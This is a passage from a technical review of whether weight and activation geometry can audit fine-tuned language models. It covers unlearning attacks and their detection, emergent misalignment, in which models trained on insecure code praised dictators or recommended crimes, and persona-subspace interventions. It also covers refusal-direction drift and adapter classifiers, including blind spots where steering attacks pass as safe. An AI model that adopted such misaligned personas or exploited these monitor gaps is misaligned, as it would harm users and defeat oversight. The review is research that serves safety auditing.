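| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| With MCU | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| With CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| With CIR and MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

MCU alone helped little, and most of the improvement came from CIR. With both, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed within about a point of the original 65.1%. On cyberattacks, combining CIR with an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss did better still, at 28.5%. The held-out sets contain only about 41 questions on cyberattacks and 29 on biology, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

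A control supports the idea that the strong components matter. On cyberattacks, accuracy after retraining was 37.2% with no removal, and it barely changed after removing 32 random directions (37.6%) or 32 middle-ranked components (36.9%). Removing the strongest components lowered it to 31.6%. A harder attack, which trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations, brought a model unlearned by gradient ascent back to 58.6%, but the model with CIR and MCU only to 28.7%.

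### What a top-k comparison can miss

Xu and colleagues associate lasting unlearning with large movement along the strongest components, whereas Xiao and colleagues find that retraining most easily undoes movement along those components. These findings can both be right, because the movement in Xu and colleagues' study was large enough to destroy the model. But an auditor who treated a small PCA distance as a sign that knowledge was recoverable could misjudge a model whose unlearning had deliberately avoided the strong components.

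Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along each of the two strongest directions and 1 along the hundredth strongest, and unlearning shifts every activation by 3 along the hundredth. The top-k subspace stays the same for any k, the PCA distance is zero and CKA is 1. Yet if the activations are normally distributed, we could use a threshold along the hundredth direction to tell whether a single activation came from the original or the unlearned model, and we would be right 93% of the time. Dividing the shift along each component by the standard deviation along that component would reveal the change, but estimating weak components reliably takes many prompts.

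Comparing weight updates avoids part of this problem. The top-k subspace of ΔW contains the directions that training changed most, even if they were weak in the original model. An auditor still has to compare the right matrices. In *Red teaming LLM unlearning*, when knowledge returned, the weight changes were mostly upstream of the matrix that unlearning had edited, so comparing that matrix alone would have missed most of them.

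Other studies look for the knowledge itself instead of the largest change. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* trained linear classifiers on the hidden features of unlearned classifiers and recovered nearly the original accuracy. The features were still there, but the output layer no longer matched them. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tests whether unlearning only hides knowledge behind refusals. It removes the refusal direction from unlearned language models and checks whether their accuracy on hazardous biology returns. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues find the directions in the weights that encode a concept by translating directions into words, then check whether unlearning changed them.

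### Detecting that a model has been unlearned

Detecting that unlearning took place is easier than establishing what it removed. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish unlearned models from the originals using the models' answers or activations. Accuracy exceeded 90% even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

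Chen and colleagues also examined the strongest singular direction of the activations in Yi-34B. NPO shifted the activations along this direction in the final layer. RMU, which pushes activations on the forgotten text towards a random vector, shifted them along this direction only in earlier layers. A classifier could still detect RMU from the activations just before the output, so comparing the final layer along this one direction would have missed the change.

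Deepak and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, identify which examples a model was supposed to forget. Their accuracy reached 99% in the best case across 258 models and four unlearning methods, so unlearning can expose the data it should protect. Zhong and Raghunathan instead look for traces of unlearning in the weight update.

None of these detectors shows whether the knowledge is gone. RMU and NPO both leave detectable traces, but when Xiao and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B after using either method to make it unlearn cyberattacks, its accuracy returned to within about three points of the original.

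## Interventions on subspaces in emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples changes its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The answers never mentioned the security flaws. Afterwards, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

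One control experiment reframed the same insecure code as material for a security course. Most of the misalignment disappeared, so it depends on the intention the examples imply as well as on the code.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two explanations of emergent misalignment. In the first, the model already represents what kind of author is writing, and bad examples shift that representation towards a harmful author. In the second, the directions that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too. The first explanation predicts that the link between narrow and broad behaviour exists before fine-tuning and runs through a structure we can find in the original model.

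OpenAI researchers found early support for the first explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025). They applied a sparse autoencoder to GPT-4o and found a dictionary direction, which they called a misaligned persona, that was active in every misaligned version they examined. Strengthening it made answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, add that about 75% of the code examples in that study had to be bad before broad misalignment appeared, compared with about 25% of the health advice.

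### What shared directions can show

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked whether fine-tuning changes activations on unrelated prompts in the same way as on the training prompts. They used LoRA to fine-tune two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on risky financial advice or insecure code. They recorded each prompt's activations before and after fine-tuning, computed the mean and top 128 principal components of the changes on the training prompts, and tried to reconstruct the change on each test prompt from these alone.

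At the last token of the prompt, the reconstructed and actual changes had a cosine of about 0.7 to 0.9. Projecting a random vector onto 128 of 5,120 dimensions would give about 0.16. The match was better for test prompts whose activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. In the middle layer, a curve fitted to that overlap explained 84% of the variation in the match, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, the overlap with training prompts explained 26%.

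The reconstruction includes the mean change, so the cosine would also be high if fine-tuning shifted the activations for every prompt in the same direction. The comparison covers only harmful training data, and training on good financial advice might shift the activations just as uniformly. It also relates overlap to how similarly the activations move, not to how harmful the answers become.

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a model that takes both images and text, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racially stereotyped answers. Another model then scored its answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most misaligned. They kept the worst of three answers to each question. The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on questions about images, and reached 41.2 on questions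 without images.

They also found that ten principal components contained 60–70% of the variance in the activations, and concluded that misalignment occupies a low-dimensional subspace. But they calculated this from the fine-tuned model's activations, not from the difference between those and the original model's. The original model's activations may be just as concentrated, since a few outlier coordinates often supply most of the variance. Their formula also doesn't subtract the mean, so the first component may largely be the average activation. To test the claim, we would need to decompose the change in activations and compare it with the change from harmless fine-tuning.

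Their steering experiment gives better evidence. Subtracting the mean difference between the two models' activations lowered the score from 70.7 to 50.4 at best, and adding more of it raised the score to 79.2. The average change therefore affects behaviour but accounts for only part of the misalignment. Further fine-tuning on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject lowered the score more, to 40.8.

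Shared geometry is weaker evidence than an intervention like this because two fine-tunes can share a change that doesn't cause their shared behaviour. For example, both may have learned to give short, confident advice. Nadaf compared three models that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice. After Nadaf removed a component common to all three, their activation changes had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Random adapters are untrained, so this control can't show whether the similarity comes from training on bad advice or on advice in general.

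The choice of measure can also make models appear to share a direction. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions that distinguish misaligned from aligned answers in models trained on different subjects. The directions for financial and sports advice had a cosine of 0.57, which fell to 0.04 after whitening. The largest cosine between any two subjects after whitening was 0.27, for code and medical advice.

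An intervention changes the subspace suspected of causing misalignment but keeps the training data the same. If removing that subspace prevents misalignment and removing a comparable one does not, misalignment develops partly through the first. This test is necessary because, in Nakamura's experiments on refusal, a direction's strength did not indicate how much it affected behaviour.

### A persona subspace in an untouched model

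Nadaf extracted the subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning:

1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation).
2. It reads the same answer twice, once after a system prompt that describes a dangerously reckless writer and once after one that describes a cautious writer.
3. Subtracting the two sets of activations, averaged over the answer, gives the effect of the description, because the words of the answer are identical.
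4. Repeating this for 12 questions and 24 layers gives 288 differences. Their four strongest directions form the persona subspace for one subject.

The four subjects were medicine, finance, sports and code. The persona subspaces of two subjects had an average overlap of 0.513. Nadaf correctly describes this as 657 times chance, since the chance level for four dimensions out of 5,120 is 0.00078. Identical subspaces would score 1,280 times chance. An overlap of 0.513 corresponds to a typical angle of about 44°, because the square root of 0.513 is about 0.72, the cosine of 44°. Random subspaces would be about 88° apart. The subspaces are therefore far closer than chance predicts but a long way from identical.

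An overlap of 0.513 could also come from two shared directions and two nearly perpendicular ones.

Nadaf repeated the extraction with system prompts that contrasted writing styles, such as formal and casual, and with prompts that contrasted topics. The last two columns follow from the reported overlaps.

| Contrast | Overlap between subjects | Multiple of chance | Typical angle |
|---|---|---|---|
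| Persona | 0.513 | 657 | 44° |
| Style | 0.801 | 1,025 | 26° |
| Topic | 0.455 | 582 | 48° |

Style subspaces overlap more than persona subspaces, and even topic subspaces overlap at 582 times chance. A large multiple of chance is therefore normal for this procedure and isn't evidence that personas are special. Nadaf relies instead on a test that combines the four subjects into one eight-dimensional subspace for each contrast. In this test, the persona subspace has an overlap of only 0.182 with the style subspace and 0.097 with the topic subspace, so it is mostly separate from both, although it has a stylistic component.

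### Removing and adding the subspace

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while projecting the persona subspace out of the activations at three middle layers. Each layer had its own four-dimensional version of the subspace, fixed before any fine-tuning. Nadaf applied the projection to every token throughout training but not during the test. An answer counted as misaligned if another model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

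A second experiment applied the projection only while an already misaligned model was answering.

| Subspace removed | During training | While answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 27.9% |
| Persona | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| Random, same dimension | 27.5% | 28.2% |

Removal during training prevented all misalignment, while removal afterwards eliminated about a third of it. Prevention during training held on all 83 groups of test questions, after a second pass through the data, and for a model trained on extreme sports advice. It also held when Nadaf first removed any component along the direction associated with the model's usual assistant character.

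An important weakness of the random control is that activations vary far less along it than along the persona subspace, even though the two have the same dimension. A random four-dimensional subspace contains about 0.08% of an activation's energy on average, and the persona subspace contains much more. Removing the persona subspace therefore disturbs the activations more, and a fair control would remove a subspace that contains a similar share of their energy. Nadaf acknowledges this and also notes that the control used only one random subspace.

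More seriously, the projection removed the behaviour that the training was supposed to teach. The share of financial answers that followed the bad examples fell from 90% to 0%. If the model never learned to give risky financial advice, it's unsurprising that the habit didn't spread. The two results also aren't independent. Both come from the same alignment score, so anything that makes all the answers look aligned will lower both. Testing the model with the projection still in place would help show whether it learned the bad advice in a form that works only while the subspace is missing.

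The reverse experiment added the strongest persona direction to the original model's activations, scaled to a fraction of the usual length of an activation vector.

| Dose | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% |

Random vectors of the same length produced no misalignment at doses up to 0.30. At 0.50, the persona direction made most answers incoherent, which explains the low final rate. Of the few coherent answers, 87% were misaligned.

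This experiment shows that the direction can cause broad misalignment, but not that fine-tuning uses it. The direction came from descriptions of a reckless and harmful writer, so adding it may resemble instructing the model to act as that writer. The evidence connecting the subspace to fine-tuning comes from the removal experiment.

### The same subspace in the weights

The projection had almost no effect on misalignment when Nadaf applied it to the weight gradient. This prevented the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream from changing along the persona subspace. The model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the restriction, and it still learned the narrow task. These runs trained fewer types of matrix than the activation experiments, so each result should be compared only with its own control.

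One likely reason is that a model can move along a direction without changing the weights that write to it. Let u be a direction in the persona subspace. Before training, a matrix W with input a writes the amount uᵀWa along u. The restriction ensures that uᵀΔW = 0, but training in earlier layers can still change the input to a′. The matrix then writes

uᵀ(W + ΔW)a′ = uᵀWa′

which can be very different from uᵀWa. The existing weights do the writing, and only their input has changed.

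The opposite restriction, which kept only the part of the gradient inside the subspace, reduced misalignment to 11.5% but also roughly halved learning of the narrow task. Some misalignment can therefore develop through direct changes along the subspace, but such changes aren't necessary for it to develop.

Edits after training also failed. In the published misaligned models, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the weight change, and subtracting it did not reliably reduce misalignment. In another test, Nadaf removed the subspace from the writing matrices and then injected the persona direction again. Misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the subspace extracted from the edited model lay inside the one the edit had removed. A third edit was meant to separate a general disposition towards misalignment from the ability to portray a bad character,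 but it damaged that ability more than it reduced the disposition.

All three edits used the persona subspace found in the activations, which had little connection to the weight directions that fine-tuning used. Their results also come from changes in the probability of fixed answers, not from judging answers the models wrote. These results don't rule out that an edit based on better directions would work.

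Nadaf identified such directions from the misaligned models' updates and prevented a new fine-tune from using them. The share of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model also lost much of its ability to portray a bad character on request. A random restriction of the same dimension did not affect this ability.

An auditor could easily miss the persona subspace in a weight update. Drake and Eberstadt measured how much of a LoRA update's energy lay along a persona direction taken from misaligned answers. After training on insecure code, the share was 3.7 times the level expected by chance, compared with 1.7 times for secure code. Because the space has 5,120 dimensions, 3.7 times chance is only 0.07% of the energy. For a persona direction built without any misaligned model, the share was at most 1.5 times chance.

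### The first training step

Nadaf used a signed comparison to look for misalignment at the very start of training. The experiment used pairs of fixed answers, one misaligned and one aligned, to questions unrelated to the training data. The behaviour score was the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. The sign of the inner product between the score's gradient and the first training step predicts whether that step makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one. Adam, the optimiser used here, changes every weight by nearly the same amount in its first step, so the changes differ mainly in whether they are up or down.

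| First step on | Mean cosine with the misalignment gradient |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| The same code for teaching | 0.0179 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Ordinary harmless conversation | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code matched with the wrong requests | 0.0317 |
| Random signs | 0.000003 |

Insecure code scored higher than the teaching version on 69% of the question groups, a statistically significant difference. This supports the idea that the implied intention has an effect from the first step. But harmless conversation scored higher than either. Every real dataset would look dangerous if compared only with random signs, so the sign of the inner product and a high score relative to chance don't identify harmful training. The complete updates of the published misaligned models scored only 0.003 to 0.004, less than a single step on harmless conversation.

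The first step also predicted which questions' answers would change most during training, with a correlation of about 0.8. This held for the teaching version too, so the prediction mostly reflects how easily each question's answers change.

After fine-tuning, 1.8–5.2% of answers were judged misaligned in the models trained on insecure code, compared with 4.5–8.0% in those trained on the educational version. Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment with the insecure code. Nadaf's results support a role for the persona subspace in misalignment from bad advice, but they don't explain why the educational framing reduced misalignment in the original experiment.

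### A partial replication

All of Nadaf's experiments used LoRA on one model at one size. This matters because emergent misalignment is inconsistent across models. In a study Nadaf cites, it appeared reliably in only two of 12 open-weight models.

Drake and Eberstadt partially replicated this result in Qwen2.5-32B. They trained a LoRA adapter on insecure code while projecting out a single persona direction, then tested the model without the projection. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they projected out a random direction. The reduction appeared with three training seeds.

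Insecure code made up 8.0% of the model's coherent code, compared with 10.4% under the random projection, so the narrow skill largely survived relative to that control. The figure for ordinary fine-tuning was 27.8%, however, so if the measurements are comparable, both projections weakened the skill considerably. The persona direction came from the answers of an already misaligned model, so this experiment confirms that removal works but doesn't show that a subspace from an untouched model would have worked.

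They tested that separately with a persona direction built from the original instruction-tuned model. Adding it to that model raised misaligned answers to 11.5%. But removing it from a model misaligned by bad medical advice left the rate at 27.3%, while removing that model's own persona direction lowered the rate from about 21% to 10%. A direction can therefore produce misalignment without being the one a misaligned model relies on. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the direction from the instruction-tuned model had its largest effect in the last layer, where removing it can't affect any later layers.

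The rate of misalignment also depended on the training method. Across four seeds, LoRA on insecure code produced 3.4% misaligned answers, while full fine-tuning on the same data produced 0.3%. For one pair of runs, Drake and Eberstadt measured the cosine between the activation change and the persona direction. On the answers that defined the direction, it was 0.11 for LoRA and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. On a separate set of ordinary answers, both cosines were negative, although the one for full fine-tuning was still lower, so treating a negative cosine as a sign of safety would have cleared the LoRA model.

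Their most surprising result was that pushing models away from the persona direction during training left the models more misaligned. The researchers fully fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, subtracted a multiple of the direction from the activations at each step, and then tested the models without the subtraction.

| Model | Ordinary training | Steered away from the persona | Steered along a random direction |
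|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose the medical examples require a value of 3 along the persona direction, and the researcher subtracts 4. The weights must then produce 7 to fit the examples. When the subtraction stops, the value is 7 instead of 3. Projection doesn't cause this compensation, because it sets the value to zero whatever the weights produce. *Persona Vectors* (2025) uses the same effect in reverse, adding an unwanted trait's direction during training so that the weights need to shift less toward the trait to fit the data.

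Drake and Eberstadt propose that removing a persona direction helps when the harm in the training data is hidden, as in insecure code, but can backfire when the harm is explicit, as in bad medical advice. Nadaf instead attributes the difference to the operation used, projection or steering. The financial advice experiment supports this, because projection prevented misalignment despite explicit harm in the data. But that experiment used LoRA on a 14-billion-parameter model, while the steering experiments used full fine-tuning on smaller and larger models, so the training method could also explain the difference.

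## Experiments on whether geometry predicts behaviour

A geometric measure is useful for auditing only if models that score worse on it also behave worse. Researchers can check this by ranking models by geometry and by behaviour and comparing the rankings. But longer training usually changes both, so the rankings can agree even if the geometry has no effect on behaviour. Interventions such as removing the persona subspace avoid this problem, provided a comparable intervention elsewhere has less effect.

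### Adapters with known training objectives

In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) registered the hypotheses in advance and trained 38 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The adapters made rank-8 updates to the query and value matrices only. Paul measured their attack success rate (ASR) on 330 harmful requests.

| Adapters | Number | How Paul made them | Mean ASR |
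|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | SFT on good answers | 11.2% |
| Inverted harmlessness | 8 | DPO that prefers the more harmful answer | 26.6% |
| Inverted helpfulness | 6 | DPO that prefers the less helpful answer | 15.3% |
| Steered | 10 | Activation directions written into the weights without training | No coherent text |
| From an earlier trial | 4 | DPO | Not in the main analyses |

Paul described each update with three kinds of features. Magnitude features measure the update's size, and shape features measure how evenly its energy is spread over its singular directions. Direction features are cosines between the update's strongest output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. These cosines are not principal angles, because Paul paired the directions by rank.

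A pilot with four inverted-harmlessness and two inverted-helpfulness adapters tested whether these features could identify the objective. Shape features separated the two groups perfectly, while magnitude features had an AUROC of 0.275. Even useless features score below 0.5 in this kind of test, so the low score doesn't mean that magnitude carried an inverted signal. Each time, the classifier learned from five adapters and predicted the sixth. With no useful features, it would estimate the probability that the sixth was a harmlessness adapter from the share of harmlessness adapters among the other five. That share is 60% when the sixth is a harmlessness adapter and 80% when it is a helpfulness adapter. Every helpfulness adapter would then get a higher probability than every harmlessness adapter, and the AUROC would be 0. Paul got exactly 0 from the query matrices alone and interpreted it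 as an inverted signal.

In the main experiment, a classifier with all the features had an AUROC of 1.00 in every comparison between categories, but the test sets were tiny. The hardest comparison, between the two DPO objectives, had five test adapters, apparently three of one kind and two of the other. Random scores would separate them perfectly one time in ten. In this comparison, the AUROC was 0.83 with only the value matrices and 0.50 with only the query matrices. Paul concludes that a change can be detected from the query matrices and identified from the value matrices. But these figures correspond to five and three correctly ordered pairs of adapters out of six, so the conclusion depends on a difference of two pairs.

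The adapters were also not fully independent. Those with the same DPO objective shared a random seed and 200 training examples, so a test adapter often differed from one in the classifier's training set mainly in its number of training steps. The two objectives used different sets of conversations, so the classifier may have separated them by topic. It may also have learned to detect DPO instead of harm, because all the healthy adapters were trained with SFT. This could be tested with adapters trained with DPO on the original, uninverted preferences.

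The classifier's drift score had a correlation of 0.72 with ASR across the 24 healthy and DPO adapters. Group membership alone could explain this. If all 14 DPO adapters complied more often than all ten healthy ones, and the score ordered the adapters at random within each group, the expected correlation would be 0.73. Paul accepts that the correlation mostly reflects group membership, since nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1.

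Among the eight inverted-harmlessness adapters, the size of the update correlated at about 0.99 with ASR, and longer training increased both. Size was therefore the best predictor of harm once the objective was known, but it didn't identify the objective and would be misleading without that knowledge. In the earlier trial, for example, the norm of the update after 600 steps of DPO was within 4% of the healthy average, although behaviour had changed most by then. Principal angles would not show the link between size and harm.

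The classifier failed on adapters made by a different method. After being trained to distinguish healthy from DPO adapters, it gave every steered adapter a lower drift score than every DPO adapter, for an AUROC of 0.00. Paul warns that such a monitor would classify steering attacks as safe. But this AUROC compares steered adapters with DPO adapters, so it doesn't show whether the classifier could distinguish steered adapters from healthy ones.

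The steered adapters also produced only degenerate, repetitive text. Llama-Guard-3-1B, the model that graded the answers, labelled 99% of this text unsafe, while GPT-4o judged none of 300 answers harmful. The experiment therefore shows how the classifier handles broken models, but not how it would perform on a working attack by another method. Including six of the broken adapters would have raised the correlation with ASR from 0.72 to 0.84, but only because of the grading error.

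Paul also trained classifiers on the models' activations, and these identified the objective equally well. The classifiers' directions had a cosine of at most 0.098 with the output directions of the weight updates, which Paul takes as a sign that the two kinds of monitor would have different blind spots. But this cosine has no clear meaning, because the output of a query or value matrix has its coordinates inside the attention heads, not in the residual stream.

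### Drift of the refusal direction

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models on about 17,000 harmless examples of reasoning and conversation. They recomputed the refusal direction during training and measured its cosine with the original. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first of ten passes through the data. They treat an absolute cosine near 1 as little drift, so a complete reversal would count as no drift, even though harmful and harmless requests would have swapped places along the direction.

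To test whether drift causes the loss of refusals, they penalised changes in the projection of the training tokens' activations onto the original direction. Unlike a subspace comparison, this penalty accounts for sign. The table shows ASR for a weak penalty throughout training, a strong penalty only at the start, and a strong early penalty combined with 1,000 safety examples.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Weak penalty | Strong early penalty | With safety examples |
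|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% | 17.6% |

The penalty also reduced the drift. Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within a point of ordinary fine-tuning in every case, so the penalty didn't work by preventing the models from learning the task. Safety examples alone lowered Llama 2's ASR only to 35.3%, so the penalty added to their effect. A penalty along a random direction would show whether the refusal direction matters specifically or whether any restraint early in training would help.

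In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples and re-estimated a multidimensional refusal subspace as training progressed. They measured drift as one minus the mean cosine of the principal angles between the new and original subspaces. Drift and attack success rate (ASR) rose together, which they describe as tight coupling. But almost anything that accumulates during training would rise along with ASR. Comparing runs of equal length on harmful and harmless examples would be more informative.

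Another experiment added a training penalty on activation changes inside the original refusal subspace. For Llama, the attack success rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.9% with the penalty, 12.0% with the best competing defence and 70.5% after ordinary LoRA training. The penalty also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, to 67% from 76% with ordinary LoRA.

The safety gain looks smaller in another column of their results, which appears to give the share of answers with the highest harmfulness score. On AdvBench this share was 21% with the penalty and 28% with the competing defence. On a second set of requests the penalty did worse, at 33% compared with 26.5%. A refusal should not receive the highest harmfulness score, so ASR probably missed many harmful answers.

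Measuring drift at a fixed layer can also mislead. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can shift the layer and token position at which researchers find the refusal direction. In a Llama 2 chat model fine-tuned on medical data, the direction had moved to another layer. Adding the original model's direction to the new layer's weights lowered the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends optimised text to a request, from 31% to 4%. Since the original direction still worked, an auditor who checked only the original layer could overestimate how much of the refusal mechanism fine-tuning had destroyed.

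### A penalty on rotation

In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Jin, Ni and colleagues tried to limit the side effects of SFT by penalising changes along the strongest directions of the pretrained weights. Like removing the persona subspace, this penalty intervenes on the geometry directly, so its success is stronger evidence than a correlation. The experiment still needs a control, because a penalty can also help by making the whole update smaller.

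Let the columns of Uₖ and Vₖ be the k strongest output and input directions of the original weight matrix. The method adds

λ‖UₖᵀΔWVₖ‖²

to the training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This term covers only the part of the update that maps the top-k input directions to the top-k output directions. Despite the method's name, it doesn't penalise the angle between the old and new top-k subspaces. To turn the subspace, an update has to connect it with directions outside it, and the penalty leaves that part free.

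With k = 1, the penalty is zero for the off-diagonal update that turned the leading direction of diag(1, 0.5) by 2.3°. It is nonzero for an update that adds 0.02 to the first diagonal entry, even though that update doesn't turn any direction.

The measured angles still fell in all three models, probably because the researchers protected 768 directions but measured the rotation of at most 512. When the top 512 directions rotate into the next 256, the change lies inside the protected block. Perturbation theory predicts that much of the rotation is of this kind, because directions with similar singular values mix most easily.

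The researchers trained each model on about 25,000 mathematics problems. They averaged its accuracy over six mathematics tests and six other tests covering science, general knowledge, following instructions, truthfulness and safety.

| Model | Mathematics, original | Mathematics, SFT | Mathematics, penalty | Other, original | Other, SFT | Other, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 25.7% | 26.0% | 41.6% | 43.3% | 43.4% |
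| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5% | 37.8% | 39.2% | 54.1% | 52.7% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.7% | 25.7% | 26.9% | 47.3% | 41.1% | 42.8% |

The penalty improved every average over ordinary SFT, but by no more than 1.6 points, and the paper reports no repeated training runs. Scoring alone can change the result by more than 1.6 points, since Llama's gain on the other tests was 3.6 points when the researchers sampled one answer per question and 0.1 when they sampled four. On the safety test, the penalty added 2.7 points for Llama and less than one for each Qwen model. Its advantage on both averages persisted after later RL on mathematics.

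They also varied the number of protected directions. Protecting every direction turns the penalty into an ordinary limit on how far the weights move. The scores for the other tests use one answer per question.

| Protected directions | Llama, mathematics | Llama, other | Qwen 7B, mathematics | Qwen 7B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | 25.7% | 41.6% | 37.8% | 51.1% |
| 256 | 26.0% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 52.9% |
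| 768 | 26.0% | 45.2% | 39.2% | 53.2% |
| 2,048 | 24.0% | 43.0% | 38.4% | 54.6% |
| All | 18.2% | 41.1% | 37.1% | 55.2% |
| Original model | 17.6% | 40.6% | 36.5% | 55.3% |

With every direction protected, Llama learned almost no mathematics, while Qwen kept its other abilities but gained little. Protecting an intermediate number of directions gave the best balance between learning and keeping existing abilities. The penalty strength λ was apparently the same throughout, so protecting more directions also restrained training more. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, protecting 768 directions penalises only 3.5% of the update's possible components. The better balance could therefore come from the choice of directions or from the smaller total restraint. Testing a weaker penalty on the whole matrix, or the same penalty on 768 random directions, would distinguish these explanations.

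Models can drift further during training and still keep more of their abilities. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which scales the training signal for each token by the token's probability, often moved the average activations of Qwen2.5 3B further from the original model than either ordinary SFT or the rotation penalty did. The model still scored 43.8% on the other tests, higher than with either of those methods. Its safety score was 66.0%, compared with 65.9% for the original model and 60.8% with the penalty. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, most of the forgetting also happened without any measurable rotation of the strongest directions.

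Jin and colleagues also computed the signed inner product of each update with the gradient of the loss on the other tests. They report that it mostly indicated improvement in Llama, whose score on these tests rose after SFT, but varied in sign between layers in the Qwen models, whose scores fell. First-order theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from only three models, and the paper is inconsistent about the sign. By its definition, a positive value means the update increases the loss, but Jin and colleagues treat positive values as helpful in their discussion.

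### Angles and the failure of merged models

Merging combines the weight updates of several fine-tuned models into one model without further training. The merged model may lose abilities that the separate models had, so merging can be used as a behavioural test of whether the updates are geometrically compatible.

*One Model to Translate Them All?* compares translation in both directions between English and four Indian languages. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B for each language and direction, using 5 to 10 million sentence pairs. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The four models that translated into English averaged 32.6 separately and 22.1 after the best merge. Those that translated out of English averaged 18.2 separately and 3.6 after merging, little better than the original model's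 2.3.

The researchers attribute the failure to the divergence of the models' main activation subspaces in the upper layers, measured by the median principal angle on the translated text. They plot these angles only for translation out of English, so the plot can't show whether angles were smaller where merging worked better. The paper's CKA values can be compared with how well merging worked. The table gives each model's average CKA with the other three in the final layer, and the share of its BLEU score that the best merge kept, calculated from the paper's results.

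| Translation | CKA with the other models | BLEU of the original model | Share of BLEU kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi to English | 0.886 | 18.8 | 89% |
| Bengali to English | 0.882 | 15.0 | 82% |
| Telugu to English | 0.829 | 5.7 | 57% |
| Tamil to English | 0.778 | 4.0 | 36% |
| English to Bengali | 0.251 | 1.8 | 22% |
| English to Hindi | 0.249 | 5.9 | 34% |
| English to Tamil | 0.119 | 0.9 | 6% |
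| English to Telugu | 0.099 | 0.6 | 3% |

CKA and the share kept have a Spearman correlation of 0.98, the strongest link between geometry and behaviour across different tasks in this group of studies. But the original model's BLEU score correlates with the share kept at 0.93, so a simple translation test before fine-tuning would have predicted the failures nearly as well. The final layer's activations also determine the next word almost directly. Models that write in different languages have to differ there, so CKA in this layer is close to a measure of the behaviour itself.

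Replacing layers gives some causal evidence. For translation out of English, replacing the merged model's last five layers with those of the model for the target language raised the average BLEU score from 3.6 to 7.2. Replacing five random earlier layers raised it only to 4.2. The late layers therefore matter more than others, but replacing them recovered only about a quarter of what merging had lost.

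Merging did less damage for German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, into which the original model already translated fairly well. The separate models averaged 24.8, the best merged model 20.9 and the original 19.4.

### Benchmarks for similarity measures

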